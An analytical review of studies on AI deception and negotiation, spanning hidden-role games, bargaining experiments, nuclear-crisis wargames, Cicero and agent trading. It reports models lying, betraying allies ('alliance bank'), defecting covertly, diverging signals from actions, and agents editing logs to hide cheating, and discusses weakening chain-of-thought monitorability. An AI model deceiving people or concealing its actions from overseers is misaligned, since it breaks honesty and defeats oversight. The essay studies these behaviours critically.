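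The main figures suggest that models lie better than they detect lies. In 100 games, werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. When players flagged a statement as deceptive, they were right 72% of the time, but they caught only 48% of deceptive statements. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner.

These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Exiling players at random would have won the village about 23 games, though these rules also allowed a day to pass without an exile. The published counts are also inconsistent. *WOLF* reports 7,320 statements, but its breakdown by role covers only 324, which is ten games' worth at the stated average of 32.4 statements per game. In that breakdown, villagers labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive, and werewolves labelled 76% of theirs. Either the villagers misled people almost as often as the werewolves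 did, or the label was also applied to statements that were merely cautious.

A recalculation from the raw counts of correct and incorrect judgements shows that players flagged 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the honest ones, only slightly better than guessing. About 72% of the judged statements carried the "deceptive" label, so a player who flagged every statement would have been right more often. But suspicion of werewolves rose from 52% to 62% over a game, while suspicion of villagers stayed at about 45%. Agarwal and colleagues don't name the model that played, so the result can't be attributed to any particular model or generation of models.

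### Three roles in a four-player game

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) simplified the game Mafia so that each role needs one ability. Their version, Mini-Mafia, has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. The game has one night, during which the mafioso kills a villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors hold two rounds of discussion and then vote. The mafioso has to deceive, the detective has to convincingly reveal what they know, and the villager has to decide which of them to believe.

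If *p* is the probability that the mafioso escapes, the model behind the benchmark is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=v\,(m-d)$$

where *m* measures the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* the detective's skill at disclosing, and *v* how strongly the villager responds to the difference. With *v* = 0, the villager votes at random and *p* is 50%. If the detective makes the better case by one unit, so that *m* − *d* = −1, a villager with *v* = 1 lets the mafioso escape 27% of the time and one with *v* = 2 only 12%. But if the mafioso is ahead by one unit, the same two villagers let the mafioso escape 73% and 88% of the time. A high *v* therefore means that the villager follows the better argument, which helps only when the better argument is true.

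Ten models played 14,000 games in 140 combinations. Costa and Vicente used some combinations to predict the results of the others, and the predictions were typically off by about 9 percentage points, compared with 18 for always predicting 50%. One model played at least two of the roles in every combination, so the formula is untested on groups of three different models.

Detection varied widely between models. Grok 3 Mini identified the mafioso 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, no better than a coin toss and less often than much smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B. In one game, GPT-5 Mini, playing the detective, immediately named the mafioso. Claude Sonnet 4, playing the villager, wrote at the end of the discussion that it was leaning towards believing the detective, but then voted to arrest the detective.

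Deceiving depended less on the choice of tactic. Nearly every accused mafioso accused the detective in return, but some models did so more convincingly. Among detectives, GPT-5 Mini disclosed what it knew in the first round of 99.8% of games, while Llama 3.1 8B did not disclose it at all in 69.9%. Some differences came from speaking order rather than skill, as detectives' win rate was 7.1 percentage points higher when they spoke last.

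### Whether detection still lags behind

In Patel's 2026 ranking, according to Blanco, the OpenAI and Anthropic models were almost equally good on the evil team, and OpenAI's advantage came from the good team. Between these two companies, at least, the difference was in detecting deception. These results don't show the pattern that Agarwal and colleagues proposed, in which the ability to deceive grows faster than the ability to detect deception.

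A separate ranking, Clocktower Radio, gives win rates for each side. Each match consists of mirrored games, so both models play both teams. In May 2026, the leader, Kimi K2.6, had won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil over 34 matches. Second-placed MiMo-V2.5-Pro had won 88% as good and 58% as evil over 26 matches. Both models won more often as good, which suggests that they are not much better at lying than at detecting lies.

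I think the gap between how well models lie and how well they detect lies has always varied between models. In Mini-Mafia, models from 2025 ranged from excellent to useless at detecting lies. I would not conclude from Clocktower that the imbalance has reversed, because the game gives the good team special powers that a Werewolf villager lacks, and a well-informed team can win without being good at spotting lies. Running current models through Mini-Mafia would test this directly.

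### Betrayal in longer games

A short game may not leave enough time for a long deception. *So Long Sucker*, a forum post about an experiment from January 2026, takes its title from a four-player game that John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950. Players compete with chips, form alliances, and can win only by eventually betraying an ally. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B played 162 games, and the ranking reversed as the games grew longer:

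| Chips per player | Typical length | GPT-OSS wins | Gemini wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 turns | 67% | 9% |
| 7 | 54 turns | 10% | 90% |

Gemini's main method was to offer to hold other players' chips in what it called an "alliance bank". It promised to return them later, kept them, and eventually announced that the bank had closed. Much of this relied on omission and official-sounding language instead of false statements, so a judge that counts only false claims would miss some of it. When four copies of Gemini played each other, they did not use the bank. They followed an agreed rotation, and each won about a quarter of the games.

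The post interprets this as a model that exploits weak players and cooperates with its equals. The simpler explanation is that copies share habits, so they easily settle on the same arrangement. The reversal could also come from differences in how well models keep track of the game, rather than from growing skill at deception. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 won none of the long games, and a reader who tried the game found that Kimi kept losing track of who held which chips. A player who can still follow the board after 50 turns has a large advantage over one who can't, whether or not either of them lies.

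The experiment is informal, and *SLS-Bench v1*, its author's results page, describes the results as exploratory because the models faced different opponents under different conditions and only three models had played enough to receive an overall score. The next version will test each model against the same three opponents.

### Skill and tendency

Clocktower, Werewolf and Mini-Mafia measure skill at lying when the rules call for it. A model playing the Demon is following its instructions when it lies, and would play badly if it never did. These games therefore provide little evidence about how readily a model lies when nothing requires it to. So Long Sucker falls in between because, as another reader of the post pointed out, its rules require betrayal but not dishonesty. A player could openly offer deals that allow for a later betrayal.

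Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, ran a preregistered test of whether models lie when nothing in the prompt suggests it. A model chose between two actions, A and B, and then sent a free-form message to another player, who chose next. A person who could not see the experimental condition classified the messages, and a reply counted as deceptive if it named the action the model had not chosen.

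In the main condition, Matching Pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so misleading the other player pays. The researchers then changed the incentives or the prompt. Each model had 144 trials in each condition:

| Condition | All eight models | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 19% | 16% | 22% | 49% |
| The other player has already chosen | 4% | 0% | 3% | 17% |
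| No rewards for anyone | 6% | 1% | 3% | 22% |
| Stag Hunt, where both can get their best result together | 15% | 13% | 6% | 42% |
| Matching Pennies, with a reminder that lying is wrong | 9% | 0% | 9% | 40% |

The second row is the best evidence that the deception was strategic, because deception nearly vanished when the message was sent too late to affect the other player's choice. The Stag Hunt results fit this explanation less well. The models misreported their choice almost as often there as in Matching Pennies, and some of those mismatches may be due to confusion. The moral reminder eliminated deception in GPT-4 Turbo but had little effect on Llama 3 70B.

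Taylor and Bergen also conclude that models with better reasoning ability, measured by scores on the MATH set of competition problems, deceive more. In Matching Pennies, the correlation between MATH scores and deception is about 0.5, but only seven models have comparable scores, so it could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet deceived more often than Claude Opus despite scoring 20 points lower on MATH. All eight models in the study predate o1 or come from families that answered directly, so the study doesn't test whether reinforcement learning on mathematics makes a model less honest.

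### Choosing to be the liar

Most hidden-role games assign the liar's role, so researchers can't see which players would have chosen it. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets the players choose. At the start of each mission, five players secretly decide to be cooperators or defectors. Cooperators earn points by helping the mission and identifying defectors, and defectors earn a bonus for sabotaging it without getting caught. The players pass a hand of cards around and each secretly plays one. Even if all five cooperate and play perfectly, there is about a 9% chance that bad draws will make the mission look sabotaged, so a defector can always blame bad luck.

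This allows separate scores for how often a model chooses to defect, how well it conceals that choice, and how accurately it accuses others. The same rules apply in ten settings. In one, the players run a hospital, and defecting means secretly favouring some patients. In another, they run a power grid and can defect by diverting electricity to the rich. The realistic settings address the objection that, in games like Diplomacy and Werewolf, a model may recognise the game and act the part, or repeat tactics from strategy guides in its training data.

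All 12 models tested in *LieCraft*, including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were willing to defect, hide their intentions and lie. This reflects a model's tendency to deceive more directly than a Werewolf win rate does. But players in *LieCraft* are still told to maximise their points, and defectors have a higher expected score than cooperators to compensate for the risk, so a model that defects may just be playing the game well. Comparing settings is more informative, because a model that sabotages a fantasy quest but not a hospital is responding to more than the points.

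Evidence from outside games is less controlled. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky looked at false statements by agents doing ordinary tasks and reports real but rare cases of a model stating an intention to lie and then lying. In *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*, Santos Paulo (2026) reports that OpenAI agents that had cheated on a cybersecurity test in July 2026 tried to edit their activity logs to hide the cheating.

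## What the written reasoning shows

When the model playing the job candidate in Zhu and colleagues' tests overstated how far an offer fell below the market range, its message alone could not show whether it had lied or miscalculated. Its reasoning trace might show which. If the model calculated the correct gap there but told the employer a larger one, it lied. A subtraction error in the trace would mean it probably made a mistake.

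Traces can also help explain a bad deal. Suppose the bicycle buyer pays $45. If she estimated in her trace that the seller would refuse anything under $44, she was wrong about him. If she estimated that he would take $32, she estimated correctly but didn't act on it. The messages could be identical in both cases, but better information about the seller would help only the buyer who was wrong about him.

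### Ten terms and one car

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, published by Salesforce AI Research in May 2026, tested whether models act on what they know about the other side. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open reasoning model, negotiated ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, car model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. The researchers gave each side random private weights for these terms, and scored each contract for each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (that side's ideal contract).

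In some conditions, one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The prompt told the informed side to use those priorities as leverage and never to give anything away for free. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1:

| Who had the list | Qwen3 buyer | Qwen3 seller | No deal | R1 buyer | R1 seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
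| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.640 | 0.411 | 11% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.627 | 0.448 | 5% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.710 | 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.681 | 0.440 | 8% |

Giving the seller a list of what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. With Qwen3, the buyer's average rose by 0.069, more than three times the standard error of the difference. The seller's average fell by 0.044, which could be due to chance, and with DeepSeek-R1 it fell by only 0.016. This is strong evidence that the list didn't help sellers, but weaker evidence that it hurt them.

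These averages appear to leave out failed negotiations. If a failure counts as zero, informing the Qwen3 seller barely changes the buyer's average (0.57 before, 0.56 after) and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31. However, the failure rates are noisy. When the researchers reran the no-list condition for a second experiment, 5% of negotiations failed instead of 13%.

### Knowing what the other side wants

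The informed models did notice the list. The researchers used a language model to extract from each trace what the negotiator believed about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and got the direction right. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers' accuracy was above 70%. One informed buyer correctly wrote in its trace, before anyone had made an offer, that the seller wanted a high price, preferred to sell a sedan and liked annual service.

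That is weak evidence of skill at reading opponents, because the prompt listed the other side's priorities. Models without the list had to infer those priorities from the conversation, and they also did better than chance.

To see what the models did with this knowledge, the researchers compared each offer with the same side's previous one. They rescaled every term to run from 0 to 1. For each term *f* that a model mentioned in its trace, *d*_f is +1 if it believed the other side wanted a higher value and −1 if it believed they wanted a lower one, and Δ_f is the change in its offer. The concession is

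$$c=\sum_{f}\max(0,\ d_f\,\Delta_f)$$

The own gain covers the *K* terms that matter most to the model itself, where *w*_k is its weight for term *k*:

$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sign}(w_k)\,\Delta_k$$

Suppose a seller cares most about a high price, which can range from $25,000 to $55,000, and a low trade-in allowance, which can range from zero to $10,000. The seller believes the buyer wants a lower price and cuts it from $40,000 to $37,000. This is a change of −0.1 on the rescaled range, so the concession is 0.1. If nothing else changes, the seller's own gain is (−0.1 + 0)/2 = −0.05, and the seller gets nothing in return for the concession. If the seller also lowers the allowance from $7,000 to $5,000, a change of 0.2 in the seller's favour, the own gain becomes (−0.1 + 0.2)/2 = +0.05.

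When models made a concession, they typically gained almost nothing or lost value, and the informed side tended to get the least in return. Qwen3 sellers usually moved toward what they believed the buyer wanted, while Qwen3 buyers moved away from what they believed the seller wanted. DeepSeek-R1 made concessions in both roles.

The own gain doesn't credit a trader for a concession that the other side reciprocates in its next message, so it could make a patient trader look weak. But the final contracts also suggest that sellers conceded without getting much in return. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior received almost the same price as sellers who got their way, within $1,000 on average.

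### First prices and forced trades

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was much more closely related to the first price proposed than to how much either side cared about price. This looks like anchoring, where an early number pulls later ones toward it. But the researchers did not assign the opening prices, so a model that opened high may also have held out longer. Only an experiment that starts the same negotiation from different prices could separate the two effects.

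The researchers then tried to improve the trades by requiring each model to write a plan before every offer. The plan had to name a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". They measured how far each deal was from the nearest Pareto-efficient contract, one that cannot be changed to benefit one side without hurting the other. For informed Qwen3 pairs, the average distance was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.074 without the plan and 0.066 with it. Both differences could be due to chance. The lists had already reduced Qwen3's average distance from 0.084 to 0.053, so knowing each other's priorities helped the pair find better contracts even though the informed seller did not profit.

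In one pair of traces, the buyer and seller each had a sensible plan, but the plans conflicted. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller planned to include the accessories in exchange for a lower allowance, and replied with an offer of $5,000 that ignored the down payment.

The instructions may have contributed to the soft bargaining. They told both sides that a deal was important and that they should seriously consider any reasonable offer, and from turn 16 they told the models to converge. Models also differ in how well they use information about their opponent. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 made full use of the opponent's actual hidden values, while GPT-4o-mini hardly benefited from them. Those values included the opponent's exact price limit, which is easier to use than a ranked list of priorities.

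### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, compared what models wrote privately, what they announced and what they did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played two-player games as leaders of fictional nuclear powers loosely inspired by the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

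On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intention, called a signal, and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at once. The models received only verbal descriptions of the 30 possible actions, not Payne's scores, which ran from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for full nuclear war. The software passed the text from each stage to the next, so a model's own forecast was part of its input when it chose an action.

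These private texts are answers to questions in the prompt, not raw reasoning traces. The prompt also required each model to justify its action in light of its forecast, which encourages a tidy explanation even if the model chose the action for other reasons.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average forecast error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 |
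| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept choosing restraint. In one game it wrote that Claude probably interpreted restraint as weakness, and it held back anyway. This resembles the car sellers, who knew what the buyer wanted and did not benefit from knowing it. But in another game, GPT-5.2 wrote that it wanted to regain territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". Losing territory may have been acceptable to a model with that goal, a possible explanation that could not be inferred from the win rate alone.

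Some models also described a danger and then left it out of their forecasts. In a game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. It wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but forecast only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, then forecast another threat.

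Hindsight makes such passages look more significant than they are. The models produced about 780,000 words, or roughly 1,200 per decision, and a text of that length about a nuclear crisis usually mentions some risk that later comes true. A fair test would count how often the same warnings appeared on turns when nothing happened.

### Signals and actions

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini 50%. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced in 84% of cases, but in the middle of the escalation scale, where tactical nuclear use begins, it went further than announced in 70% of cases. Payne interprets this as deliberate deception that exploited a reputation for honesty.

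The timing of the signals weakens that interpretation. According to the appendix on the decision process, each side saw the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action. A false signal therefore could not mislead the other side about the current move, although it could affect the sender's reputation. Payne also describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint with a surprise strike on turn 19 of one game. But on that turn GPT-5.2 both signaled and chose 725, an expanded nuclear campaign.

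The simulation then raised that action to 1000. Its rules included random accidents, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one. Payne's main text attributes both of GPT-5.2's full-scale nuclear wars to accidents that raised its choices of 725 and 950, although several footnotes describe the wars as deliberate. Only Gemini chose full-scale war. The summary of how often each model crossed each nuclear threshold still includes GPT-5.2's accidents.

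### Criticism of the scenario

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. These figures depend heavily on the rules. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Escalation reduced both sides' forces, but a player trying to win still had good reason to escalate further than its opponent.

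The prompts encouraged the same behavior. One scenario included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again", and the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, it may have been repeating its role description.

Payne replies that the same briefing produced very different play. In a scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic nuclear threat in a 16-turn game. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how often any of them would use nuclear weapons if the rules made using them disastrous for both sides.

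The effect of deadlines is also uncertain because, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. Playing the same crisis with and without a time limit would settle the question. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe their own wargame between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They expected escalation after reading Payne and earlier work, but their AI players at first avoided war, though they did stage nuclear demonstrations.

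### What a trace can leave out

A model's trace may omit what determined its choice. Training that rewards only the answer and its format, as R1-Zero's did, does not directly reward a complete account of how the model reached that answer. For example, a model negotiating to buy a car could settle on a price because of the seller's opening offer, but justify it in the trace with arguments about the car.

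Researchers have mostly studied this problem for safety reasons, to learn whether someone who reads a trace can catch a model misbehaving. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called this kind of monitoring promising but imperfect, and warned that changes in how developers build models could weaken it. In tests from the same year, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading traces worked better than watching actions alone, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor.

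Reinforcement learning can make traces more faithful, but not reliably. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that the improvement depends strongly on the training data, including its diversity. A model trained mostly on mathematics might therefore write less faithful traces when reasoning about a rival's motives than when solving equations.

The outlook for monitoring models worsened in late 2026. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reports that several of the properties that make these models possible to monitor are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining improves what a model can work out without a written chain of thought, and that reinforcement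 learning can increase its control over what it writes there. OpenAI's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Reasoning traces may therefore be better evidence of how DeepSeek-R1 bargains than of how leading models from late 2026 do.

### When a trace is enough

The facts a model states in its trace are more informative than the ones it leaves out. A model generates its offer from text that includes the trace, so if a seller's trace correctly states beforehand that the buyer wants a sedan, the seller had that fact available, and ignorance of it doesn't explain a bad offer. But the opening price may still have determined the offer even if the trace never mentions it.

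To find out what caused a move, researchers have to change something and run the model again. The car experiment varied the model's information with ranked lists and the format of its reasoning with forced trade plans. Researchers could also edit a belief in the trace, for example by replacing "the buyer wants a sedan" with "the buyer wants a truck", and let the model continue from there. If the offer stays the same across many samples, the model was probably not acting on that belief.

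Payne's design would make a similar test easy, since the software already passes each forecast to the decision stage. Someone could rerun Claude's eleventh turn against GPT-5.2 with a correct forecast in place of its own. This would show whether Claude chose its action because of the mistaken forecast or would have chosen it anyway.

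## Matches between models and people

Payne's simulated nuclear crises, like most experiments so far, set models against other models. People may react differently from models to the same offer or threat. Some researchers have people play against a model. Others have people and models play the same game separately and compare the results, which is easier but can't show how people and models would treat each other.

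### Cicero

Meta's Cicero, the first program to reach human level in the version of Diplomacy where players exchange messages, came out almost two years before o1. A planner chose its moves, and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote messages to fit them (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

On each turn, the planner used the board and the conversation so far to predict what the other six players would do, then chose Cicero's orders. It gave the language model an "intent", which listed those orders and the ones a message should encourage its recipient to give. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might write a message asking for it. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or were strategically unwise.

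Cicero's language model learned from 12.9 million messages in human games. Its planner learned by self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. DORA had learned conventions that human allies don't share, and the penalty was meant to keep Cicero from doing the same.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than twice that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

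Cicero's designers tried to make it honest. When it wrote to another player, the intent behind the message contained the orders it planned to give at that moment. To label human messages with intents, the designers used a model trained only on games where a lie detector found no deception about orders. Critics have nonetheless accused Cicero of deceiving its allies.

Cicero's design explains how both sides could have a point. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and it played the most recent one. It could promise to support France while planning to do so, then change its plan after a message from Germany and attack France on the same turn. Nothing in this procedure required it to keep the promise or warn France. It also picked the move that was best for Cicero from those the recipient might plausibly make, and based its message on that move. Experts who read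 its unfiltered messages in 126 situations judged 93% of them consistent with its plan. That is a good record of honesty about current intentions, but it doesn't show an ally whether those intentions will last.

Cicero's language model did little strategic planning. A reasoning model has to do both the planning and the writing, as in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy harness. However, they tested models only against other models.

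### Students and models negotiate the same job

In 23 of the 167 human sessions in Zhu and colleagues' PieArena, two business-school students negotiated the terms of a short consulting job. They had to agree on the start date, division, city, monthly salary, signing bonus and housing reimbursement. Each of the 13 models negotiated the same terms with a copy of itself 20 times.

The main score is joint value (the total surplus) as a fraction of the most any contract could create. Raising the salary doesn't change the total, because the candidate gains what the firm loses. A signing bonus can raise it, because the candidate has debts and prefers cash up front. Suppose a $1,000 bonus is worth $1,200 to the candidate and costs the firm $1,050. Replacing $1,000 of salary with that bonus leaves the candidate $200 better off and the firm $50 worse off, so the total rises by $150.

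The student pairs averaged 0.874. This table shows nine of the models, with and without the planning harness:

| Model | Without harness | Deals out of 20 | With harness | Deals out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 19 | 0.970 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 20 | 0.948 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.943 | 18 | 0.941 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 19 | 0.941 | 18 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 19 | 0.962 | 15 |
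| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 18 | 0.895 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 19 | 0.903 | 20 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 0.780 | 19 | 0.860 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 20 | 0.860 | 12 |

Without the harness, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did better than the students by more than chance would explain, and six of the 13 models did worse. Reasoning alone doesn't separate the two groups, since o4-mini, a reasoning model run at high effort, scored slightly below GPT-4.1, which answers directly. The other models ran at their default reasoning settings, so a low score may partly reflect a default that uses little reasoning.

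With the harness, no model did significantly worse than the students. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the harness ensures a minimum level of performance, but their averages leave out failed negotiations. If failures count as zero, the harness raises Claude Opus 4.5's average from 0.76 to 0.90 but lowers Grok 3's from 0.81 to 0.72 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.75 to 0.52. Some of these failures may be clerical, because a deal counted only if both sides recorded identical terms. The harness also gives a model more text to handle. In negotiations between different models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly calculated the value of its own deal 80% of the time without the harness and 57% with it.

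### GPT-5 against students

In the other 144 sessions, students negotiated with GPT-5. One group tried to sell it a small apartment property during their last class. They negotiated only the price, and the gap between the two sides' limits was $200,000. In the 68 deals that Zhu and colleagues analysed, GPT-5 got an average of 60.3% of the $200,000 and the students got the rest. GPT-5's share was 58% without the harness and 62% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

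However, GPT-5 always played the buyer, and no students played this case against each other, so there is no human buyer's result for comparison. Part of the 60% could come from playing the buyer.

The second group negotiated a job offer with seven terms, and students played both recruiter and candidate. GPT-5 always had the harness. The students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation and did the exercise as a take-home assignment. In 40 deals, the students got 53.8% of the value and GPT-5 got 46.2%.

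Zhu and colleagues report that the trained students did not reliably outperform GPT-5. But their true average share could plausibly be between 45% and 63%, so the result is also compatible with a clear human advantage. The coaching may have helped the students do better here than in the property sale, but the case and setting also differed.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, claimed MBA-level performance in its title. The revised version drops the phrase and reports that a leading model matched or exceeded the student baseline in these settings. In each case, fewer than half of the participants said they were MBA students, and most of the others were studying another business subject. Of the 64 students in the property case who described their experience, only four negotiated often or professionally. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students did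 about as well as professionals. This makes the participants a reasonable baseline, although they all came from one school.

The format was also narrow. Each negotiation lasted at most six rounds of typed messages, and the students could earn course credit, feedback and a chance in a lottery, but not the money they were negotiating over. They had no long-term relationship to protect and no way to check a claim with a third party. The results support the claim that GPT-5, a model from August 2025, could be competitive with business students in short written negotiations, which is more modest than the claim in the original title.

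### Lies in the business cases

Zhu and colleagues counted lies in the negotiations between different models. These are the numbers of lies per 100 messages without the harness:

| Model | All cases | Haggling over one price | Several issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9 | 24.0 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 35.4 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.9 | 37.6 | 30.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
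| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.8 | 36.2 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5 | 22.6 | 28.9 | 19.6 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 19.7 | 46.8 | 6.4 |
| Grok 4 | 11.3 | 20.6 | 6.7 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 5.8 | 11.7 | 3.1 |

Reasoning models appear at both the top and bottom of the table, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, is near the top. The kind of negotiation matters about as much as the model. o4-mini lied seven times as often when negotiating only the price as when negotiating several issues. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over price rewards claims about costs, urgency and rival offers that the other side can't check. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception and told twice as many lies when there were several issues.

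Lying was associated with only a small gain. In deals over several issues, telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with getting 3.2 percentage points more of the value. By that estimate, a model that lies in every third message to an honest opponent would gain about one percentage point. The lies may not cause even that gain, because models that lie more may also bargain harder in other ways.

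The revised paper adds a check on the judge model, GPT-5. Two people independently counted the lies in 96 transcripts, and GPT-5's counts had a correlation of 0.755 with their average. The two people's counts had a correlation of only 0.64 with each other, so what counts as a lie is partly a matter of opinion. GPT-5 was also the best of eight candidate judges on those same transcripts, so its correlation is slightly inflated. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 is probably real, but a gap of a few points could come from the judge. The table also can't show how often GPT-5 lied to students.

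### Mafia games by people and by GPT-4o

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared how well models and people deceive in the game Mafia. The researchers ran 35 games in which copies of GPT-4o played all ten roles, including two mafia, and could choose when to speak instead of taking turns. They took 28 human games from an existing collection. GPT-4 Turbo then read each daytime transcript, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and named the two players it thought were mafia. The study treated lower accuracy as a sign of better deception, on the assumption that a good liar is hard to pick out from a transcript.

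This is how often the detector found at least one of the two, depending on how much of the game it read:

| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All | 52% | 59% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people, but the evidence is weak. The overall difference is about six percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few games. The human games also had slightly fewer players on average, so random guessing would succeed 40% of the time in them and 38% in the GPT-4o games. That explains more than a third of the gap. On the fourth day people deceived better than the models, though only 17 games lasted that long.

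The transcripts also differed greatly in length. GPT-4o wrote about 270 messages per game, averaging 110 words each, while people wrote about 73 messages averaging six words, for totals of nearly 30,000 and 430 words. Kao and colleagues argue that long transcripts did not overwhelm the detector, because it improved as it read more days. But that shows only that an extra day of evidence helps, and the same evidence might have been easier to use in a shorter text.

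Copies of one model also write alike, whether or not they are mafia. GPT-4o's mafia players had to blend in with other copies of GPT-4o, whereas a human liar has to blend in with nine people who each write differently. The result might change if the model had to hide among people. Because GPT-4o answers without a long chain of thought, the experiment doesn't test whether reasoning training improves deception.

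### Real money and real goods

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people traded chips in groups of three and received their gain from one randomly chosen game as a bonus. Groups of models then played from the same starting positions. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), the human and model groups created similar total value, but the models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.

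Only the people had money at stake. A model doesn't keep its winnings, so paying it can't make it try harder. Real stakes still matter because they give the model a client who has actual preferences and bears the consequences of the result.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested Claude agents as traders for 69 employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and each employee received a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a purchase that might have scored well in an invented case with fixed payoffs.

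Anthropic ran the market four times. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody in the run that counted and in one other. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large because the median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 in one run, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another.

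The people who did worse mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or sales once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave those instructions.

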